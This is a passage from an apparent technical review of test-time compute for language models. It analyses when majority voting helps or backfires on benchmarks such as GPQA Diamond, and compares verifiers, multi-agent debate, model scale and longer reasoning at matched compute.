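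Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall in practice. They collected 400 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and simulated votes among different numbers of them. The pattern appeared on high-school physics questions from MMLU and on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check. On AVeriTeC, larger votes raised accuracy on claims where the model's most common answer was right and lowered it on the rest. On one of the harder claims, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time.

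Single-sample accuracy alone doesn't predict how voting will affect accuracy. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) plots five cases with two possible answers, all of which start at 75% accuracy and diverge as more samples are added. If a model is right 75% of the time on every question, the accuracy of a large vote approaches 100%. If it is always right on three-quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. If it is always right on 60% of the questions and right 37.5% of the time on the rest, accuracy falls to 60% with a large vote.

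Accuracy when voting over a few samples is also a poor guide to accuracy with unlimited samples, as *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows. If a model's success rate on a few questions drops from just above 50% to just below it, the accuracy of a five-sample vote barely changes, but an unlimited vote gets those questions wrong instead of right.

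With four options, accuracy on a single question can rise and then fall as samples are added. Suppose the model picks the correct option 40% of the time, one wrong option 45%, and the other two 7.5% each. A vote is right 40% of the time with one sample, 43% with five and about 33% with 64, and its accuracy approaches zero as the number of samples grows. Taking a few samples helps because the two unpopular options become less likely to win. As more are added, the popular wrong option becomes increasingly likely to beat the correct one.

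### Backfire on GPQA Diamond

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) used all 198 GPQA Diamond questions to measure how often voting lowers expected accuracy. It drew 64 samples per question from two small models without a reasoning mode, at a temperature of 0.7. A question counts as a backfire if a vote over 64 samples has lower expected accuracy than a single sample.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
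|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy with a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions that backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised it overall, because the gains per question were larger than the losses. A question that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one that it gets right 60% of the time can gain 40. If 60 out of 100 questions are of the first kind and 40 are of the second, a large vote lowers accuracy on 60% of the questions but raises overall accuracy from 36% to 40%.

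Voting with these models is therefore still worthwhile for someone who cares only about the total score. The backfire rate matters more to a chemist with one hard question, because voting over many samples may reduce a modest chance of getting the right answer to almost zero.

The backfire rate is also less alarming than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how often the vote is wrong. With only about 64 samples per question, a 64-sample vote uses nearly all of them, so its measured accuracy on most questions is either 0% or 100%. Llama's 31.3% accuracy corresponds to 62 questions right and 136 wrong. Of those 136, 130 count as backfires, and the other six presumably had no correct samples. Any model that fails most of a test will backfire on most questions, unless it never produces the correct answer.

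Random guessing would have a backfire rate of about 75% on this measure, even though voting does a guesser no harm. A guesser's expected accuracy is 25% with any number of samples, but in any set of 64 guesses, a wrong option would come out ahead on about three-quarters of the questions. Llama's backfire rate is lower, at 65.7%. Bahuguna acknowledges that Llama is close to chance and treats Qwen as the main evidence. Some of Qwen's backfires may also be near-ties that another 64 samples would decide differently.

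### The preregistered test

Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and fixed the thresholds before testing the hypotheses on the other 151, although three questions from the exploratory stage ended up in the test set. The main prediction was that at least 33% of questions would backfire with each model. The observed rates were 60.3% for Qwen (95% interval 53.0% to 68.2%) and 65.6% for Llama (58.3% to 73.5%).

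That was an easy standard to meet for models this weak, since the backfire rate is close to the vote's error rate. Still, the test shows that the result wasn't limited to the first 47 questions, which were easier than the rest. Qwen's overall gain came entirely from those 47, where voting raised its accuracy from 41.8% to about 53%. On the other 151, its accuracy was 31.8% with both one sample and 64.

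Results also differed by subject. With Qwen, voting backfired on 67% of the 93 chemistry questions, 50% of the 86 physics questions and 37% of the 19 biology questions. The rates for Llama were 69%, 67% and 42%. The biology sample is very small, and the study doesn't explain why voting backfired most often in chemistry.

Two small models on one benchmark are limited evidence for a general warning. All six of the more capable models that Komiyama and colleagues tested gained accuracy on GPQA Diamond from a vote over unlimited samples. Using eight samples per question, Althoubi found that voting produced a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of the questions a model usually gets right, for every model and dataset tested. Voting therefore does almost all of its harm on questions the model usually gets wrong.

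### The ceiling for choosing the number of samples

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could choose the number of samples for each question. Bahuguna calculated how much this could gain by using the answer key to pick the best of seven sample counts, between 1 and 64, for each question. Accuracy would reach 48.6% with Qwen and 44.0% with Llama, about 14 and 17 points above a single sample.

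Part of that ceiling is luck, because each question's count was chosen and scored on the same samples. To correct for this, Bahuguna chose the count on half of each question's samples and scored it on the other half, over 500 random splits. With counts up to 32, the ceiling fell from 46.1% to 43.9% for Qwen and from 40.7% to 38.1% for Llama. The splits left too few samples to check a count of 64, where the overstatement is probably larger. The study's revised estimate of the possible gain over a single sample is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Voting with 64 samples on every question provides 3 to 4 of those points.

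Even the corrected ceiling requires information that is hard to get. A large vote is usually best when the answer the model gives most often is right, and a very small vote when that answer is wrong. Reliably telling these cases apart would mean knowing whether the answer is correct, which is the original problem. A system that could do this would also have a better option than a small vote, because it could rule out the wrong answer and choose among the other three.

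### Three signals that failed

Bahuguna tested whether cheap signals from the model's own output could guide the choice.

The most obvious candidate, agreement among the samples, did not meaningfully improve accuracy. The system drew eight samples and accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. It scored 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, both about 0.1 points below always voting over 64, and none of the 22 settings tested was meaningfully better. Like adaptive stopping, the rule reduced sampling, using 37% fewer samples with Qwen and 29% fewer with Llama. But it was unlikely to prevent many backfires, because when eight samples mostly agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer.

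The study also grouped questions by the share of samples that backed the winning answer:

| Share of samples behind the winner | Qwen: winner correct | Llama: winner correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement among samples helped somewhat to identify correct answers with Qwen, but not with Llama. It can also be of little help with larger models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's majority answer was correct on 48% of GPQA questions, and on only 52% of those where at least 80% of the samples agreed.

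Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so low entropy suggests confidence. The system took four samples and accepted their most common answer if the average entropy was low enough. Otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. It matched the 64-sample vote to within 0.1 points for both models on the 151 test questions, though the threshold had been tuned on those same questions. The average entropy was a poor measure of confidence in the answer because only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a typical chain was the answer, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

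The answer-token margin avoids that dilution. It is the log-probability of the letter the model chose minus that of the next most probable letter. Bahuguna drew another 12,672 samples from Qwen to measure it. Even samples that disagreed with the majority had a median margin of at least 20.4, meaning the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as probable as any other. The reasoning seems to fix the answer before the model writes the letter.

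Across all questions, the margin exceeded 10 in 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones, so it can help a little to identify questions that the model tends to answer correctly. But a vote chooses among samples of the same question, and there the difference between correct and incorrect samples was −1.4 points (95% interval −5.0 to +2.2). The margin therefore doesn't help to pick the right answer when samples disagree. The study didn't include a selection rule based on the margin, so a rule that used only extreme values might still work.

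### Why samples agree on wrong answers

Bahuguna does not explain why agreement fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) partly explain this in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They asked how much independent samples would agree on wrong answers if the model had fixed preferences on each question. They estimated those preferences from some runs and used them to predict the agreement in others.

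On GPQA Diamond, fixed preferences accounted for 81–93% of the agreement with GPT-4.1 and essentially all of it with five open-weight models. The convergence theorem predicts this. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, independent samples will settle on it without influencing one another. The analysis doesn't show where the preference comes from.

Other signals may do better. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) divided 128 samples from Qwen3-1.7B into 16 groups of eight. They weighted each group's most common answer by how well its samples agreed, and gave the group's remaining weight to groups with similar reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, this scored 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote of the 16 groups.

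On a test that large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the baseline was weak. It gave every group one vote, however divided the group's samples were, and counted ties as wrong. A plain vote over all 128 samples would use some of the information the baseline discarded. Sakai and colleagues also found that the whole gain came from the weights based on agreement within groups, and a full count contains closely related information.

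Bahuguna cites a more promising signal from Iwase and colleagues, who cut off a chain of thought partway and had the model complete it again. Correct chains reached their original answer again more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test. This method requires extra generation, so to be worthwhile it would have to improve accuracy more than using the same tokens for additional votes.

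### What a verifier would change

A vote is right only if the correct answer is the most common one. A perfect verifier could pick out the correct answer even if it appeared in only one sample. In the second set of Qwen samples, at least one of the 64 was correct on about 95% of the questions, while the 64-sample vote in the main experiment was right on 37%.

Lucky guesses inflate that 95%, as they did in the five-answer test by Komiyama and colleagues. The measure is more informative for open-ended problems, where they are rare. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reports that, with more samples, accuracy from voting on mathematics problems soon levelled off, while the chance of at least one correct sample kept rising.

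In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions given to GPT-4o-mini on programming problems. This raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 100 attempts from 82% to 90%. But they also show that varied instructions need not help a majority vote, because a rare correct answer can become slightly more common without becoming the most common answer.

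Real verifiers are imperfect, but their scores can be used to weight the vote. Wu and colleagues prove that if each vote is weighted by a reward model's score, the result converges to the answer with the largest total weight as the number of samples grows. Suppose 40% of samples give the correct answer and 60% give the same wrong one. With enough samples, the correct answer wins if its average score is more than 1.5 times that of the wrong answer.

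Their results with 32 samples show the benefit on mathematics:

| Model and test | One answer | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 28.6% | 36.1% | 39.7% |
| Llemma-7B, MATH-500 | 30.0% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Llemma-7B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 80.0% | 85.4% |

The weighted vote scores 2.5 to 5.4 points higher than the plain one, but the table lists the same compute for both, so it apparently leaves out the compute used for scoring. The reward model has 34 billion parameters, about five times as many as the models that wrote the answers. Reading every solution once would therefore take nearly five times as many arithmetic operations as writing it. The same compute could instead generate samples for a much larger plain vote, though that vote might still score lower, because extra samples don't change which answer the model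 is most likely to give.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines several imperfect verifiers. For an 8-billion-parameter model on college-level MMLU questions, its fitted curves level off at about 74% for majority voting, 85% for the combined verifiers and 99% for at least one correct sample. Guessing inflates the 99% figure, as it does on GPQA.

A verifier helps more when its scores are more accurate. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gave half the gain of a perfect one when choosing the best of 4,096 candidates. The simulation assumes a constant correlation, but a model that checks its own answers, as in AgentVerse, is likely to be least reliable on the questions that voting gets wrong.

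Chen and colleagues tested this kind of self-checking by having GPT-3.5 review each answer and then voting only among those it judged correct. As samples were added, accuracy on the physics questions fell and then rose, and on AVeriTeC it rose and then fell, as it did with plain voting. Filtering changed which answers had the most votes, but adding samples still didn't reliably improve accuracy.

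## Whether the answer changes with stronger models

Most controlled comparisons of voting, debate and recruited teams used models that now look weak. The MASLab models got about half of GPQA Diamond right and could write at most 2,048 tokens per call. Current models reason at length before they answer, and the best get more than 95% right. The older results may understate what teams can do, because stronger models may follow their roles more reliably and judge one another's reasoning better. But teams may also help stronger models less, because these models make fewer mistakes and their long chains of thought may already include much of the checking a second agent would do.

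### Larger models from one family

Huang and colleagues tested a single agent and three multi-agent methods, including debate and AgentVerse, with each of four sizes of Qwen-2.5 (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters). Larger models generally raised accuracy for every method on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Debate performed best overall, with particularly strong gains on GPQA Diamond. AgentVerse made format errors with the two smallest models, so Huang and colleagues suggested that methods with roles or structured messages need a minimum level of model ability.

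The results don't show that debate overtakes voting as models grow, since the two tied on GPQA Diamond with the 72-billion-parameter model.

On the GAIA assistant tasks, the stronger GPT-4.1 gained more from debate than GPT-4.1-mini did, but less from AgentVerse. Tools also helped GPT-4.1 more. A simple tool-using agent improved on a plain call by 171% with GPT-4.1 and by 91% with GPT-4.1-mini.

### Many small calls or one large one

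Using a larger model may work better than applying these methods to a small one. When Wunderlich and colleagues repeated their MMLU-Pro tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every setup scored below 53%, whether it used voting, debate, mixture-of-agents or self-refinement. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% with a single chain of thought per question.

In the running-time estimate, arithmetic and memory transfer both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so one call to the 70B model takes as much compute as about nine calls of the same length to the 8B model. At that budget, the best 8B setup was about 13 points less accurate than the single 70B call. The largest 8B setups used more compute than that call and were still less accurate.

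Adding small models to a team of large ones didn't help. A mixture-of-agents with three 70B proposers, two 8B proposers and four layers scored 67.5%, while one with just the three 70B proposers and two layers scored 70.1% with a quarter as many calls.

By contrast, Wu, Sun and colleagues found that small models with voting could beat larger models using the same number of arithmetic operations. They tested mathematics, where a small model may know the necessary methods but apply them unreliably. Voting can't supply a fact about enzyme kinetics that the model never learned. The results may also differ because Wunderlich and colleagues stored both their models at four bits per parameter, which may have harmed the smaller one more.

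Their result is for MMLU-Pro, but scores from two other studies suggest it also holds for GPQA Diamond. In Bahuguna's backfire experiment, a vote over 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.9%. In MASLab, one chain of thought from Qwen-2.5-72B scored 47.0%. If the chains were equally long, the vote used about six times as much compute. The studies used different prompts and graders, so the ten-point gap is approximate.

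### Longer thinking or more agents

With a reasoning model, another way to use the compute budget is to let one agent think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared this with several kinds of team. Each system had the same cap on thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one call, while each team divided it among its members.

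The four models were Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The questions, from FRAMES and MuSiQue, require a model to chain several facts, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. They test general knowledge, not graduate science. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two question sets.

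| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Team with roles | Debate | Judge picks an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

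In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps that workers complete in turn. In the last column, several agents answer independently and a judge chooses one answer. This design is the closest to self-consistency, but it uses a judge instead of a vote, so the study doesn't show how voting compares with longer thinking. A fifth design, in which agents solved subtasks in parallel, always had a lower average score than debate.

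The single agent leads at every budget except the smallest, which is too small for useful reasoning. Its lead over debate shrinks from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000. Splitting a small budget leaves each agent too few tokens to reason well. At large budgets, the single agent has stopped improving and the teams nearly catch up.

The budgets were caps, and the systems didn't always use them fully or equally. On MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000, the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent showed about 260 thinking tokens per question and the sequential team about 530. The single agent was still more accurate. Of the 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the team's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final response didn't.

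Leaving prompts out of the budget also favours the teams, because the tokens they use to read one another's messages aren't counted. This matters less for reasoning models if agents share only their final answers. If each call in the earlier nine-call debate includes 20,000 tokens of private thinking before a 600-token answer, the debate uses 203,400 tokens and nine independent votes use 187,200. The debate then uses 9% more tokens than the votes, whereas without the private thinking it uses more than three times as many.

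### A possible exception with the strongest model

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, did better on MuSiQue with debate than as an ordinary single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up. The gap averaged 3.8 points and was 5.1 points (47.0% against 41.9%) at 5,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela treat two systems as indistinguishable if their 95% intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If Pro answered the same 1,175 questions as Flash, the 5.1-point gap would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test.

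Much of debate's advantage seems to come from the single agent stopping too early. When the prompt asked the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering, debate's average lead fell to 1.6 points. On FRAMES, Pro did about equally well with debate and with a single agent. In a wider test of Gemini versions with no cap on thinking, both the single agent and the sequential team did better with stronger models, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

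Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument for single agents. Let *C* be the full context available to one agent, *M* the messages that a team passes on from it, and *Y* the correct answer. The agents write *M* from *C*, so *M* can't contain more information about *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal reasoner would therefore do at least as well with the full context as with the messages.

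But real models are not ideal reasoners. By the same inequality, a chain of thought adds no information beyond the question and what the model already knows, yet writing one often improves the answer. A message from another agent could help in the same way, by making information easier to use.

Under the theory, teams can also win when a single agent uses its context poorly. To test this, the researchers damaged the context given to Qwen3. The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced at random, but the sequential team did better at 70%. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead at the highest levels tested. GPQA questions are short and clean, so this advantage should rarely matter there.

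### Training models to debate

Most of these models learned to solve problems alone, so stronger models might gain more from debate if their training included it. *Learning from Self-Debate* tests this with Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. During training, the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. A program then puts two of them into a new prompt, and the model writes further answers after reading both. The training rewards correct answers at both stages.

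The trained models did better in debates than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and also improved when working alone. The tests covered only competition-style mathematics. The standard debate used twice as many calls as the baseline, a vote over first answers.

The paper's theory predicts that even a trained debater gains less from each successive round. Suppose the urn in its version of the urn model starts with ten balls, and each round adds five from the answers the agent reads and one from its private critique. If the critique favours the correct answer 20 percentage points more often than the agent's current belief does, the agent's expected accuracy rises by 1.3 points in the first round, 0.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third.

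### Reasoning effort on GPQA Diamond

Some current models let users choose how much effort to spend on reasoning. LLM Reference's *GPQA* leaderboard lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at three effort settings, all tested by Epoch AI. It scored 84.8% at low effort, 91.9% at high and 93.1% at maximum. The first increase is 14 questions and the second is only about two, which is within the margin of error. The leaderboard doesn't give token counts for these runs, so it can't show whether a vote over several low-effort answers would match one high-effort answer for the same compute.

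In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) tested both voting and reasoning length on GPQA with smaller models. For voting, they used 1 to 64 samples from nine Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. For reasoning length, they drew 32 answers per question from each of three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, then sorted each question's answers into five groups by number of reasoning tokens.

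This sorting doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer. A model may write a long chain because it is stuck, so long chains could be less accurate even if stopping them early would lower their accuracy further. A setting such as Kimi K3's effort level is a better test because it changes the amount of reasoning directly.

Artola Velasco and colleagues mainly studied whether extra compute was worth its price. In their detailed results on GSM8K, a little more compute increased the value to users, but beyond some point the price rose faster than the benefit. They report similar market outcomes on their other datasets.

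### How much is left to gain

Strong models already score so high on GPQA Diamond that any method has little room to improve their accuracy. The table gives Epoch AI's results for several leading models, as listed by LLM Reference.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Score | Average questions missed out of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 96.4% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 95.8% | 8 |
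| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Maximum | 95.6% | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Maximum | 95.4% | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 93.1% | 14 |
| Grok 4.7 | Extra high | 92.7% | 14 |

The 25 highest scores on the leaderboard include none for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the later Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon. Even a perfect score would beat Gemini 4 Argon by only about seven questions. Recchia and colleagues marked the same number of Diamond questions as unreliable, although these may not be the ones Argon missed.

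A comparison of methods at this level would have almost no statistical power. Suppose a single call misses seven questions and a debate among copies of the same model corrects some of them. With one run of each method, the debate would need to correct six and introduce no new errors to show a significant gain under the sign test. If it introduced one new error, it would need to correct eight, which is more than the single call missed.

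The set could still be useful with a strong model at low effort. Kimi K3 missed 30 questions at that setting, which leaves more errors on which to compare voting, debate and longer thinking at equal compute. Ferreira and colleagues' 23-model study already included some reasoning models and found debate and voting about equally accurate on GPQA Diamond.

### Products that reason in parallel

OpenAI's Pro and Google's Deep Think are paid modes that use extra compute on a question, partly by exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* listing gives the developers' own scores for three versions: 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 93.8% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

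The clearest comparison is for GPT-5.2, because There's AI For That's *AI model leaderboard* also gives a score for the ordinary reasoning version, GPT-5.2 Thinking. It scored 92.4%, which is 0.8 points below the Pro version, a difference of fewer than two questions. The nearest comparison for Deep Think is with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is dated a week later and scored 94.3% without the Deep Think label. On this test, switching to the newer model would have helped at least as much as using Deep Think.

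Developers' scores can differ from independent ones, but for Kimi K3 they are close, with Moonshot reporting 93.5% and Epoch AI 93.1%. The listings omit the number of parallel attempts and the token count for the special modes, so those modes' scores aren't evidence that voting or debate improves accuracy for the same compute.

Developers also have a financial reason to use more compute than a question needs. In a hypothetical example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% accuracy at a cost of $1, and it charges 25% above cost. If the user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents, the user is better off by $1.09 after paying for the cheaper mode and by $0.55 after paying for the expensive one. The provider earns about 6 cents from the cheaper mode and 25 cents from the expensive one, so it prefers the expensive mode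 as long as no competitor offers better value.

### Harder science questions

Independent testers have moved to harder questions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists the nine tests in the company's current Intelligence Index, which no longer includes GPQA. Three cover science: HLE-Diamond, drawn from the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam; the hard subset of CritPt, made up of research-level physics problems; and Terminal-Bench-Science, which gives agents scientific tasks to do on a command line. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with a score of 65, but readers can't tell from a combined score how much models could still improve on each test.

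HLE-Diamond and CritPt are closer substitutes for GPQA than Terminal-Bench-Science, which also tests how well an agent uses a computer. The main matched-budget studies (Ferreira et al., Wunderlich et al., and Tran and Kiela) used none of the three.

Price and running time make such a comparison difficult with the strongest models. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 averages 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on the index, though many of those tasks are longer than a science question. At that rate, nine independent attempts would cost about $239 per task, and a three-round debate would take more than two hours if each round took as long as a single attempt.

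Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra used tokens more efficiently than almost every other model near the top of its index. A fair test would therefore use the same model for voting, debate and longer thinking, and record the tokens each method used.
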